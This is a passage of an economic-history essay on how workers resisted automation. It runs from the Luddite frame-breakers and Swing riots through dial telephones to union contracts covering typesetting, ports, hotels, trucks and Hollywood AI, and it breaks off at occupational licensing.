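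Early in 1811, knitters at the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires from the frames they objected to, disabling them without lasting damage. When the hosiers would not compromise, a crowd broke fifty frames. Later that month a meeting of hosiers recommended that the trade return to the old prices for traditional stockings. The agreement seems to have held over the summer, but it broke down in the autumn. In November attackers broke into a hosier's house at Bulwell and smashed his wide frames but left the standard ones alone. The hosiers offered better rates again, and some makers of silk stockings added sixpence a pair.

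The knitters could therefore influence pay, at least among hosiers willing to negotiate. But each agreement failed because those hosiers could not stop the others from selling cheaper stockings. The attacks were also partly aimed at other workers. Some Luddites broke frames because women were working them.

Frame-breaking was already punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony when Parliament made it a capital crime in March 1812. *The Frame Breaking Act* was to last two years. In the House of Lords debate of 2 March, Earl Grosvenor predicted that it would only make "the artful more artful". Nottingham's town clerk worried that informers would stop talking if their evidence could get a man hanged. Randall agrees that the Act was useless for prosecuting anyone, but thinks that the threat of hanging, together with more troops, quietened the region.

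The knitters then formed a committee, collected signatures across the county and lobbied for a bill to regulate the trade. The Commons weakened it and the Lords rejected it on 24 July. Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012) reprints the debate, in which every recorded speaker opposed the bill. The Earl of Lauderdale opposed its two main proposals. He argued that a legal minimum wage would lead masters to dismiss their men when trade was slack, and that a ban on cut-up stockings would forbid a cheap article that people wanted, at home and abroad, to protect an expensive one. Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, said that the country owed its superiority in manufacturing to machinery.

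The croppers had started from a stronger legal position. They raised the nap on woven cloth and sheared it level, and an old law prohibited the gig mill, a machine that did the raising. Workmen asked Parliament to enforce this law. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history of the period, a Commons committee of 1806 was not inclined to support them, and Parliament repealed the old rules in 1809. Small clothiers who feared the new factories wanted to keep a limit on the number of looms in one building. In its *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture*, the committee wrote that their fears were groundless, and that even if factories were spreading, it would not follow that the law should stop them. It considered it every Briton's birthright to use his capital as he saw fit.

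Owners were still cautious about the shearing frame, which threatened to end the croppers' trade. Randall attributes its slow spread partly to fear of what the croppers would do. William Horsfall installed shearing frames near Huddersfield in 1807, and others followed from 1809. Trade then collapsed, and small master dressers, whose hand-finished cloth cost more, lost business and reluctantly bought the machines too. In one night in February 1812, about a hundred men with blackened faces broke the frames in two workshops near Huddersfield.

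The croppers had probably gained a few years' delay. Owners feared attacks with hammers and fire, which required no training, so the croppers' skill doesn't explain the delay. Their skill did give them a reason to resist, as in Krusell and Ríos-Rull's models.

### The hand-loom weavers

Resistance to machines did not always last. Cotton spinners rioted against new machinery in 1779 but then stopped, because displaced workers could find work in weaving. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how cheap machine-spun yarn created a golden age for hand-loom weavers between about 1780 and 1800. By some accounts, a weaver could earn forty shillings for a four-day week. The table gives their figures for the following years, with earnings in old pence (twelve to the shilling).

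| Period | Hand-loom weavers in cotton | Average weekly earnings | Power looms in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | Very few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 200,000 to 250,000 | 75 pence (1830) | At least 100,000 (1833) |

Workers in cotton factories earned 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 pence in 1820. Over the same period, weavers went from earning twice as much as factory workers to earning a fifth less. Adjusted for prices with the economic historian Robert Allen's index, the weavers' earnings fell by more than half in those fourteen years. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy, and found that the average had dropped from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Weavers were petitioning for help when they gave evidence to such committees,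 so they had a motive to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them reported the same decline.

How far this counts against the second premise depends on how skilled the weavers were. Acemoglu and Johnson call them skilled artisans in their introduction but later say weaving was easy to learn and needed no great expertise. The second description fits plain cloth better. The number of weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820, and many of the newcomers were former spinners, which would have been unlikely if the work had taken years to master. The fall in plain weavers' pay from forty shillings a week is therefore weak evidence about skill, and better evidence that high pay may not last in a trade that is easy to enter, whether or not the work is mechanized.

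The timing supports this reading. Most of the fall in wages came before 1820, when power looms were still few. If each of the 14,150 machines did the work of three hand looms, a generous guess for that date, they replaced about 42,000 weavers. Over the same period, 56,000 people joined the trade. This comparison ignores changes in the demand for cloth and the effect of machine competition on the price of all cloth, so it cannot show exactly how much each cause contributed. But crowding must have caused much of the decline before the power loom completed it. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

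It is harder to explain why so many weavers stayed. The historian David Landes thought they did so partly out of obstinacy, because they disliked factory discipline and valued their independence. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that the weavers had few alternatives. Cotton factories did not hire on a large scale until the 1820s, machines already did much of the spinning, and no other industry was booming. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration listed the change to power looms among the causes of surplus labour in manufacturing districts.

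The weavers delayed losing their jobs by accepting less pay, an option that the cost rule sometimes leaves open. They cut their price year after year and worked longer hours, perhaps fourteen to sixteen a day by the 1830s. There were still more than 200,000 of them nearly thirty years after their wages began to collapse.

They could not get help from the law either. Fewer than one British man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively when wages fell most steeply. After three days of riots against power looms in Lancashire in 1826, some manufacturers tried to set a minimum wage for weavers, but the government would not enforce it. As in Nottingham, employers willing to pay more could not make their rivals do the same.

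### The Swing riots

Threshing, or beating the grain loose from its husks, required a flail and physical strength. It provided farm labourers with up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold, and women and boys could operate it. From August 1830, labourers across England, joined by some village craftsmen, burned ricks, attacked officials and broke machines in the name of another imaginary leader, Captain Swing. The riots included more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. Soldiers put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

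In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) measured how strongly the riots were linked to threshing machines. Nobody had counted the machines at the time, so they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, usually because a farm was for sale or a manufacturer was listing its customers. They added machines recorded in official surveys of agriculture. They then compared 9,674 parishes, using a count of riots that other historians had compiled from court records and newspapers. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a known machine and in 13.6% of the others. After adjusting for population, occupations and distance from the first riot, they found that each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

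This comparison could mislead in several ways. Farmers may have avoided the machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Some third factor may have encouraged both machines and riots. The record of machines also has large gaps. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised a machine in only 36 of them.

Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where farmers bought machines but had no other connection with riots. Economists call this an instrument. They chose heavy soil, which is rich in clay. Early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, and British clay was difficult to farm, so farmers grew more wheat on lighter land. A parish with more clay should have had fewer machines, and it did. Going from no heavy soil to nothing but heavy soil went with 0.033 fewer recorded machines per parish and 0.214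 fewer riots. If the soil affected riots only through the machines, dividing one figure by the other gives the effect of a machine:

0.214 / 0.033 ≈ 6.5 riots

The estimate is about eighteen times as large as the simple one, but the missing machines inflate it. If the sources recorded only one machine in nine everywhere, roughly the rate in the parishes where rioters attacked them, each recorded machine would represent nine real ones, and the effect of a real machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. That would still be a large effect, given that 86% of the country's parishes had no riot.

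The other doubt is whether soil could have caused riots by some route other than the machines, since wheat districts might have differed from the rest in ways that made labourers angrier. Parishes with light and heavy soil had similar occupations, population density and spending on poor relief, and soil made no difference to unrest before 1830. This is good evidence that the machines were a cause, though not the only one. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire and says the useful question is why the forest was dry, since somebody will always throw a match.

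The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers had access to other work or common land. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre, it was only a third as strong as in the other half. Labourers there could leave for a town, which Caprettini and Voth describe in Hirschman's terms as choosing exit over voice. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons, on which poor families had often kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because neither uses the soil method, which is too imprecise in half the sample.

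It is much less certain whether the riots changed what farmers did. An early version of the study, a discussion paper with the same title, reported in its summary that the adoption of technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in areas that had rioted. If that were right, unskilled men with no vote would have delayed machines for longer than any skilled group of their time. But the result is missing from the published article's abstract and main text, and the main text does not explain why. It may have been cut to fit the journal's short format, or it may not have held up. Until someone publishes the evidence, it is safer not to rely on this finding.

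There are weaker signs of influence. Caprettini and Voth cite evidence from the period that the risk of protest made some farmers reluctant to adopt labour-saving methods, as it had made mill owners wary of the croppers. They also cite research that links the riots to the political reforms that followed. However, the Reform Act of 1832 gave very few labourers a vote, and it gave them no say over the use of threshing machines. The labourers had some power to frighten employers, which the first premise overlooks, but they had no way to use it to win an agreement that would last after the soldiers arrived.

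### Telephone operators

The change to dial telephones caused no unrest comparable to the Swing riots. Voth points out that most technologies, including dial telephones, displace a few per cent of the workforce at a time, whereas threshing by hand had employed a large part of the rural workforce for months every year.

American telephone companies employed women at switchboards to connect calls by plugging in wires. By 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators, and AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) classes the job as middle-skill because of its pay and the qualities companies looked for, such as quick hands and a calm temper. But few operators trained for years, and as many as 40% left in a year.

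Dialling eliminated most of this switchboard work one town at a time. The final change to dial took a few minutes, after the company had spent two or three years preparing for it. Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on 2,846 towns and cities with no more than 100,000 people, where the change usually happened all at once. By 1940, 261 had switched. Because the towns and cities switched in different years, and most had not switched by 1940, the researchers could compare women in otherwise similar places with and without dial service.

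Feigenbaum and Gross tracked the operators themselves through the census. Women usually changed their surnames when they married, so the normal methods of matching records don't work for them. The researchers instead used family trees that descendants had built on a genealogy website. They found about 27,000 operators again ten years later and compared each one with working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood.

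Telephone operators whose town had switched were eight percentage points less likely than those in other towns to still be operators a decade later, a drop of about a third. Those over 25 were about seven points less likely to be in any paid work. Women who kept working were more likely to have changed occupation, and on average they had moved into jobs that paid 5% less, while operators in other towns had moved into jobs that paid 8% more. The losses would have been larger if fewer operators had been planning to leave anyway. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that a year later the telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33. Many had been unemployed in between.

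Young women who came after them did much better. The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a town switched, yet the shares of young women who were working, married or at school did not measurably change. As a share of young working women, operators fell by 1.52 percentage points, while restaurant workers rose by 0.83 points and secretaries and typists by 0.54. Newspapers carried about 20% more advertisements for typists and waitresses, so employers seem to have found new work for women who would once have become operators. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns and in places that the Depression hit hardest. The 2024 journal version keeps the main findings and adds that some of the growth was in new kinds of work.

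Neither the younger nor the older operators chose this outcome. The younger women were better off because other employers happened to want them and they had not yet spent years learning a job that was about to disappear. In this occupation, the most experienced women had the least protection. Experience did help some of them keep a job, since the calls that still needed an operator, such as long-distance and emergency calls, were complicated. But there were far fewer of these jobs, and the company decided who got them.

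The company also chose the timing. AT&T's engineers began to recommend dialling for large cities in 1917, and managers of its regional companies decided when each exchange would switch, subject to approval from regulators. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. The size of a town predicted the date better than anything else. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections and one with 10,000 has almost 50 million, so switchboards became hard to run as towns grew, and dialling saved the most money in the largest ones.

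Towns where operators had a union were somewhat more likely to switch to dial before 1940. Managers may have switched to get rid of unions, but the pattern might also exist because unions and dial exchanges both tended to appear in bigger, richer places. Population explained almost ten times as much of the variation as any other characteristic.

AT&T used manual switchboards until 1978, nearly ninety years after automatic switching was invented. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to the way billing, prices, equipment and customer service had all developed around the operator. AT&T had to change them before dialling became profitable, and in small exchanges dialling stayed unprofitable for decades. An operator in a country town in 1950 therefore had her job for reasons that had little to do with how hard she was to replace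 at the switchboard and nothing to do with whether she consented to automation, so the job's long survival does not show that operators successfully resisted the machine.

### The reply that craft workers were not professionals

One defense of the common claim is that knitters and croppers were not professionals in the modern sense. The knitters liked to think of themselves as independent artisans, but Randall says they struggled to keep any real autonomy. When their delegate Thomas Large spoke to a meeting of London artisans in 1812, his audience firmly corrected him on this. Hosiers set the price of the knitters' work, and outsiders with some money to invest could buy frames and rent them to newcomers. Many croppers worked together in a merchant's shop, where he could watch them. Neither group had the kind of discretion that lets a doctor ignore a computer program.

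The reply is right about the differences, but accepting them means giving up the second premise to save the claim. The croppers had long training and still lost. If they lost because they lacked discretion over their tools or control over who entered the trade, then it is that discretion or control that protects a doctor. The case for professionals then has to rest on the third premise.

The history is biased in the other direction, however, because historians study the croppers precisely because machines ruined them. Workers whose skills no machine could match would have had no reason to riot, and would not appear in a list of displaced workers. These cases show that long training can fail to protect people once a machine, or a cheaper worker with a better machine, can produce something customers will accept, but not how often the work took more skill than a machine could match.

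The closest thing the knitters had to a modern profession's legal powers was a charter that Charles II had granted to their company, a body much like a guild. They believed it allowed only traditional stockings and permitted the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles". They defended this restriction much as professions defend licensing today, by arguing that buyers could not easily tell bad work from good. Lauderdale replied that they might as well ban worsted stockings on the assumption that everyone would wear silk. Parliament refused to write the restriction into law, and a knitter who destroyed frames himself risked transportation and, after March 1812, hanging.

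## Unions and the power to stop work

The knitters of 1812 could get better rates from some hosiers, but they never won a rule that bound every hosier. In the twentieth century a few groups of workers obtained such rules without help from a legislature. Their unions negotiated with the main employers in a trade as a group and could stop work at all of them. Several of these groups did work that takes little time to learn, so their contracts test the first premise, that the employer decides in unskilled work. The contracts also bear on the third premise, because hotel cleaners and dockworkers, not only professionals, have held this power.

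### What a stoppage is worth

When a union threatens to strike over automation, it in effect adds the cost of a strike to the price of the machine. Suppose a port terminal could save $5 million a year with automatic cranes, and loses $1 million each day it cannot unload ships. A ten-day strike would cost it two years of savings. If the union demands that the terminal keep the cranes out for a six-year contract, agreeing means giving up $30 million. The terminal should refuse if it expects a strike to last less than a month, and agree if it expects a longer one.

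If one crane operator refuses to work beside the machine, a colleague can take her shift, but all the operators together can close the terminal, even if it could train a substitute for any one of them in a few weeks. Their strength depends on how many of them stop, how long they can live without pay, and whether the mechanics and lorry drivers cross their picket line. Long training helps, because it makes substitutes harder to find. But skilled workers whose employer has a full warehouse may have less power than unskilled workers whose employer sells something that quickly loses its value, such as a daily newspaper.

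Once a few supervisors can run the new machine, a strike costs the employer much less. A union therefore has the most bargaining power before the machine arrives, but its members may not yet see the danger then, and the employer may refuse to discuss a machine it has not decided to buy.

### One occupation or many

Unions with this power have used it in different ways. Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, attributes the difference to who belongs to the union. When a machine takes over one task in a plant, the people who do that task may lose their jobs. Their colleagues keep theirs, and may gain if the firm becomes more profitable or the work around the machine becomes cleaner and safer. A craft union organises a single occupation, so its members bear nearly all of the loss while others gain, and Parker expects it to resist. An industrial union organises everyone in the plant, including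 those who gain, so he expects it to accept the machine and ask for help for those who lose their jobs.

His explanation assumes that union leaders want to stay in office. If the leaders of an industrial union fight a machine and lose, the members they fought for leave the plant, and those who remain never wanted the fight. If they accept the machine, the union shrinks, but mostly by losing the members who had a reason to vote against them. A craft union's leaders cannot accept a machine this safely, because all their members face the same threat.

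The argument does not depend on skill. But Parker acknowledges that craft unions tend to be smaller and their members more skilled, so a comparison between the two kinds of union could also reflect the effects of training or size.

### The New York typographers

Parker's main example of resistance is Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, known as "Big Six", whose members set the type for New York's newspapers. Two inventions threatened them after the Second World War. In teletypesetting, a punched tape drove a machine that cast lines of metal type. By 1951 news agencies were selling stories already on tape, so a newspaper could print them without its own typographers setting the type. Photocomposition did away with metal type.

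The union prepared for a long dispute. In 1948 its members voted 5,902 to 993 to pay more into a defence fund, which raised their total contributions to 10% of their earnings. That year's contract let the papers use substitutes for traditional typesetting only during a strike, and the contracts of 1950 and 1953 repeated the restriction. While the restriction lasted, the city's daily papers ran no teletypesetting machines in their composing rooms, although about 3,000 were in use elsewhere in the country.

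In 1955 the publishers agreed that Local 6 members would operate the new equipment. Under the 1961 contract, a paper that wanted to use tape had to train twice as many operators as it needed, for 70 weeks at full pay, and post a typographer for every three automatic machines. These rules, which the union negotiated, made the equipment more expensive than typographers without forbidding it, and by 1962 only papers that printed editions outside New York found tape worth buying.

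The publishers still wanted to set stock-market tables from outside tape. In December 1962 the typographers went on strike under a new president, Bertram Powers, and stopped every daily paper in the city for 114 days. The publishers won permission to use tape for two-thirds of the material they had wanted, and promised in principle to pay into an automation fund run by the union. Members rejected the deal by 1,621 to 1,557. They accepted it on a second vote, when they were losing the support of their parent union and the other newspaper unions.

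In 1965 the typographers halted production without walking out, by holding union meetings in the composing rooms during working hours. The contract that followed barred the papers from introducing automated equipment without the approval of both the local and its parent union. It also required the papers to pay all their direct savings from outside tape into the union's fund. That left publishers little reason to buy the tape, so this clause alone might have kept most of it out. Members approved the contract by 442 votes to 28.

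Contracts that admitted even a little new equipment were much harder to pass. The 1961 contract failed once and then passed by 3,798 votes to 3,548. Parker takes the pattern as evidence that the leaders were following their members. The number of votes cast ranged from fewer than 500 to more than 7,000, so the ballots may not all reflect the same people's opinions, but the pattern held for more than twenty years.

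The typographers renewed their veto in 1967 and 1970. By the spring of 1970 their meetings occupied the composing rooms of *The New York Times* for 17 hours a day. A smaller paper, the *Long Island Star-Journal*, argued that it would go out of business unless it could automate. The union refused and struck the paper in March 1968, and it closed for good.

The veto ended in 1974, after the publishers had found a way to print without the typographers. Court orders against the slowdowns gave the publishers some relief in 1973, but the union got the orders lifted and resumed the slowdowns at the *Daily News*. By then the *News* was running photocomposition machines with staff from outside the union. After 19 days of slowdowns, it used the machines to set the paper. Powers destroyed a printing plate made on the new machines, police arrested him, and the typographers walked out. This time the other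 newspaper unions crossed the typographers' picket line, and the *News* kept publishing. The typographers settled after 16 days.

The typesetters knew as much about setting type as they had in 1965. But the *News* could now produce a paper without that knowledge, and the people who printed and delivered it came to work. New York's newspapers dealt with ten separate unions, several of which hoped to represent whoever ran the new equipment. The photoengravers, for instance, saw that a new process might bring their craft more work.

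In return for unrestricted use of machines, the publishers guaranteed a job for life to every regular typographer and substitute who stayed, even if the two sides never signed another contract. They also improved pensions and offered up to $15,000 to those who retired early. Members approved the settlement with 96.1% of the vote. The terms were generous for a union that had just failed to stop a newspaper from publishing. One likely reason is that the guarantee would cost less each year as typographers retired, while the savings from the machines would continue.

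### The unions that welcomed automation

Other American unions took the opposite position in the same years. In 1956 George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions, said that "labor welcomes these technological changes". When a congressional committee held nine days of hearings on automation in 1955, no union or management witness opposed it. The federation's industrial unions, which represented whole workforces in industries such as cars and steel, asked for advance consultation, retraining, severance pay and early retirement. They also asked employers to reduce staff by attrition, leaving jobs unfilled when workers left. Over time they turned more to legislation, including better unemployment benefits and free community college.

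The leaders knew that some of their members would lose out. Walter Reuther of the United Auto Workers told Congress that automation would tend to eliminate unskilled and semi-skilled jobs. He and others supported automation because they expected the remaining work to be less tedious, more skilled and better paid.

This fits Parker's theory, but his comparison is uneven. Local 6 bargained with particular employers over particular machines, while much of the evidence about the industrial unions comes from pamphlets, speeches and testimony. A national leader risks little by welcoming automation in general, and the typographers belonged to the same federation throughout their fight. Parker also found no direct evidence that ordinary members pressured the industrial unions' leaders, though he argues that the leaders acted as if members had.

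Some craft unions welcomed machines too. Time magazine cited the Amalgamated Lithographers as proof of how far American unions had come since the days of loom-breaking. The lithographers stood to gain from the new typesetting equipment because they were among the unions that tried to represent the workers using it. The number of occupations in a union may matter less than whether a machine threatens most of its members.

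### Dockworkers

Parker counts Rotterdam's dockworkers as a craft union, and they did resist. In December 2015 they rejected an offer from the port's employers. According to Fortune (2015), their union expected automation to eliminate nearly 20% of the port's jobs within two years. The union wanted a nine-year freeze on layoffs, and the employers offered four and a half. In January 2016 the dockworkers shut down the port for 24 hours, and more strikes followed.

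Under the July settlement, as reported in Maritime Professional's *Rotterdam Unions, Container Firms Reach Deal on Job Security* (2016), the companies guaranteed jobs until 1 July 2020 for people who had held permanent contracts since the start of 2015, and opened a scheme for older workers to those aged 60. The guarantee ended about four and a half years after the employers' offer, so the strikes do not seem to have lengthened it, although they may have helped to win other terms. The machines stayed in the port, which had already expanded with highly automated terminals. A union official, Niek Stam, complained to the European Transport Workers' Federation that the unions had been denied any dialogue about the effect on workers.

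Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts got further. The Maritime Executive reported that their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation. After a three-day strike in the autumn of 2024, it settled for a partial ban. The *Master Contract* between the union and the employers' alliance, USMX, applies from Maine to Texas until 30 September 2030. It prohibits remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes and fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction".

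Employers may introduce other labour-saving technology only after following a set procedure. They must notify the union before they buy it, and the two sides then have 120 days to negotiate staffing locally. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The union can therefore delay a partly automated crane and influence how many people work with it, but cannot forbid it. When a terminal uses the newer stacking cranes to serve ships and lorries at the same time, it must have at least one operator for each machine. An employer that breaks the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day, and the union may withhold labour if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation.

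The top hourly wage rises from $39 to $63 over the six years. A dockworker reaches the top rate after four qualifying years of at least 800 hours each, which is less time than many translators spend studying. The contract also continues a payment, begun in 1960, of a dollar on each ton of containerised cargo that union members did not pack or unpack. The payment gives dockworkers part of the saving from containers, which long ago took most of that packing away from the docks.

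Higher wages also give the employers a stronger motive to automate once the ban expires. West Coast dockworkers accepted machinery in 1960 in exchange for job security and compensation. S&P Global reported that in a later contract round they had less success making up for what they had already allowed at automated terminals.

### Hotel workers

UNITE HERE, the national hospitality union, used that 1960 agreement as a model for contract language on robots, tablets and software, according to The Meeting Magazines. Its Las Vegas affiliate, the Culinary Workers Union, represents cleaners, porters, cooks and bartenders, among others. In 2018 the affiliate's members authorised a strike over a new contract but did not need to hold one. The casinos agreed to give notice of new technology and provide free training.

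The 2023 contracts added money and time for workers displaced by technology. Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023) reports that Caesars agreed to give six months' notice of AI or robots and to offer affected workers retraining, severance and continued benefits. In Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers*, Ted Pappageorge, the union's secretary-treasurer, put the severance at $2,000 for each year worked. Workers could not block the machines, but a cleaner with ten years' service who lost her job to one would get $20,000.

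Pappageorge says that the union invokes its technology clauses several times a month. That shows the clauses are used, but not how often they change a casino's plans. New York's hotel workers went further in a contract that began in July 2026. Their union, the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council, says that hotels used to have the right to introduce technology unilaterally. Hotels must now give 120 days' notice and bargain first, which gives workers more power than notice alone but less than the veto the typographers had.

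### Truck drivers

The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, have sought laws requiring a person in the cab. A strike against the companies that employ their members would not stop a new company that runs trucks without drivers. So the union needs a rule that binds firms it does not bargain with, like the laws some states have passed on clinicians and AI.

In 2023 the California legislature passed a bill, sponsored by the Teamsters, to require human safety drivers in heavy autonomous trucks for at least five years. The vote was 69 to 4 in the Assembly and 36 to 2 in the Senate, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and a nearly identical one the next year. In his second veto message, which the California Air Resources Board reproduces in *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous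 Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024), he noted that 35 other jurisdictions already allowed companies to test such trucks.

California prohibited self-driving heavy trucks altogether until April 2026, partly because of union objections. The California DMV announced the end of the ban in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before applying to operate heavy trucks commercially, a manufacturer must now test them for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one. The rules guarantee a human driver only for the first stage of testing. The Teamsters sued in August and called the rules "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs, according to DiFeliciantonio's *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (2026). The drivers had delayed the trucks in California for years, but companies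 were free to develop them in other states.

### Writers and actors

Hollywood's writers and actors have scarcer skills than hotel cleaners, and some are famous, but they also relied on strikes. The writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won rules on AI. Studios may not require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they are given was generated by AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) kept these protections in its 2026 contract, which runs to May 2030, and added a requirement that studios notify the union when they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. Studios must also discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, if the union asks, but writers did not gain the right to refuse it.

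The actors' contracts distinguish a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a particular actor, from a synthetic, a figure made with generative AI that resembles no identifiable performer. A studio generally needs an actor's consent to use her replica, except for alterations that stay close to what she performed. The Association of Talent Agents' *Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several additions to these rules. For films that start shooting in July 2027 or later, a studio will need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub her performance into another language. A studio that uses a replica it did not create must pay at least the standard day rate.

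Synthetics are a greater threat because a studio needs no actor's consent to use one. Studios must still give notice and bargain first. They have also agreed that they do not intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" compared with both an actor and an actor's replica. If a studio breaks these terms, the union may seek damages above what an actor would have earned.

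According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the contract does not define "significant additional value". Observers had expected SAG-AFTRA to ask studios to pay an actor's earnings into a fund whenever a synthetic performer took a role. Studio sources called this a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the delay and uncertain outcome of arbitration to discourage studios from using them. That is plausible while synthetic performers save little money, but the deterrent will weaken as the possible savings grow. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) reports critics' objection that the actors cannot strike over AI until 2030.

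One clause protects the power to strike. During a strike, studios may not use an actor's replica in any case where they would need her consent and she could refuse to work. Without this clause, a studio might have kept production going with the disputed technology, as the *Daily News* did against the typographers.

| Workers and contract | Can they keep the machine out? | What else they won |
|---|---|---|
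| New York typographers, 1965 | Yes, by veto | All direct savings from outside tape |
| New York typographers, 1974 | No | Jobs for life, up to $15,000 for early retirement |
| Rotterdam dockworkers, 2016 | No | Jobs guaranteed to July 2020 |
| Las Vegas hotel workers, 2023 | No | Six months' notice, retraining, severance |
| US East Coast dockworkers, 2024 | Full automation only, until 2030 | Staffing rules, arbitration, large pay rise |
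| Screenwriters, 2026 | They can refuse to use AI themselves | Notice and discussion of licences for AI training |
| Actors, 2026 | Most replicas, by refusing consent | Notice, bargaining and possible damages over synthetics |

The dockworkers' ban is stronger than any protection the writers or actors have against a machine that needs no human performer. An actor's veto is valuable, but it covers only her own face and voice, which she did not acquire by training. On this evidence, the first premise is wrong as a general rule about unskilled work.

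It is still a fair description of most unskilled jobs in the United States, because few unskilled workers belong to a union. White (2026), in *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism*, puts membership at less than 10% of workers and only about 6% in the private sector, compared with more than 30% of workers outside agriculture in the 1940s and 1950s. The groups in the table are also well known partly because they won something.

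### Do unions slow automation?

Single disputes cannot show what unions do on average. The best comparison in Parker's account is between New York's composing rooms, which had no teletypesetting machines before 1955, and the rest of the country, which had about 3,000. The contracts directly explain this large gap, but it concerns one technology in one city with an unusually strong union local. Telephone exchanges may be a counterexample, since dial service tended to come earlier to towns with an operators' union.

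According to Parker, cross-country research by Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2022) found that unions reduce technological unemployment. Unions might do this by keeping machines out, or by making employers retain and retrain people after the machines arrive. Firms with strong unions might also protect their existing staff and hire fewer newcomers, who then find work elsewhere. An unemployment rate alone cannot show which of these happened, so the finding does not establish that unions slow automation.

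### The price of a veto

A union's veto over automation can ruin the employer. The *Long Island Star-Journal* warned the typographers that it had to automate to stay in business, and it did not survive their strike. The *World Telegram & Sun* and the *Herald Tribune*, two of the city papers that had tried photocomposition in the 1950s or bargained over tape, had also disappeared by 1974. All of these papers faced competition from television, so the union's rules were at most part of the cause. In Rotterdam, the union worried after its victory that the long dispute might have weakened the port against its rivals, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation's *18-month negotiation ends in job security for workers on Rotterdam dock*.

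Union militancy can also lead employers to automate sooner. An article on the history website Brewminate argues that aggressive demands may have this effect. The *Daily News* may be an example, since a paper that loses most of its working day to union meetings has a strong reason to learn how to publish without the people holding them.

The typographers could answer that they never needed a permanent veto. A man who was forty in 1948 could have worked to retirement age before the publishers were free to automate, and his younger colleagues gave up the veto in exchange for jobs they could not lose. East Coast dockworkers accepted containers and have received income from them since 1960. In both cases, workers used their power to refuse a machine mainly to get a share of the savings. A group entitled only to advance notice would have found that much harder.

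The younger colleagues did well out of the settlement partly because it shut out people who might have entered the trade after 1974, who had no vote on it. The papers had little reason to hire new typographers, so the local shrank as its members left or retired, and the parent union disbanded in 1986.

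## Licences and the legal power to keep a machine out

The typographers' veto bound only newspapers that had signed their contract, and it ended once the *Daily News* could publish without them. An occupational licence can give workers a similar power without a strike. The government enforces it against every business in a state, including firms that have never employed anyone in the occupation. About 20% of US workers hold a licence, twice the share who belong to a union, according to *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025).

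Licensing is the most obvious power that the third premise attributes to professionals. If it protects only occupations that take long training, the protection may still come from skill. But skill is not necessary if the law can give the same protection to a job that anyone could learn in a day.

### How a licence makes a rival unlawful

Guilds held this kind of power in many European towns before 1800. A town's rulers gave the masters of a craft the sole right to sell its products there, and the masters set standards and inspected workshops. Ribbon-makers' guilds in several German cities obtained bans on a loom that wove many ribbons at once, and an imperial edict of 1685 extended the ban to all of Germany. Merchants in Basel, which lay outside the empire, adopted the loom, and ribbon-making became the city's main industry.

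A modern licensing law lists the acts within an occupation's scope of practice. Its rule against unauthorised practice penalises anyone who performs those acts for others without a licence. Doing the work well is no defence, so an unlicensed person who sets a broken arm perfectly still commits an offence.

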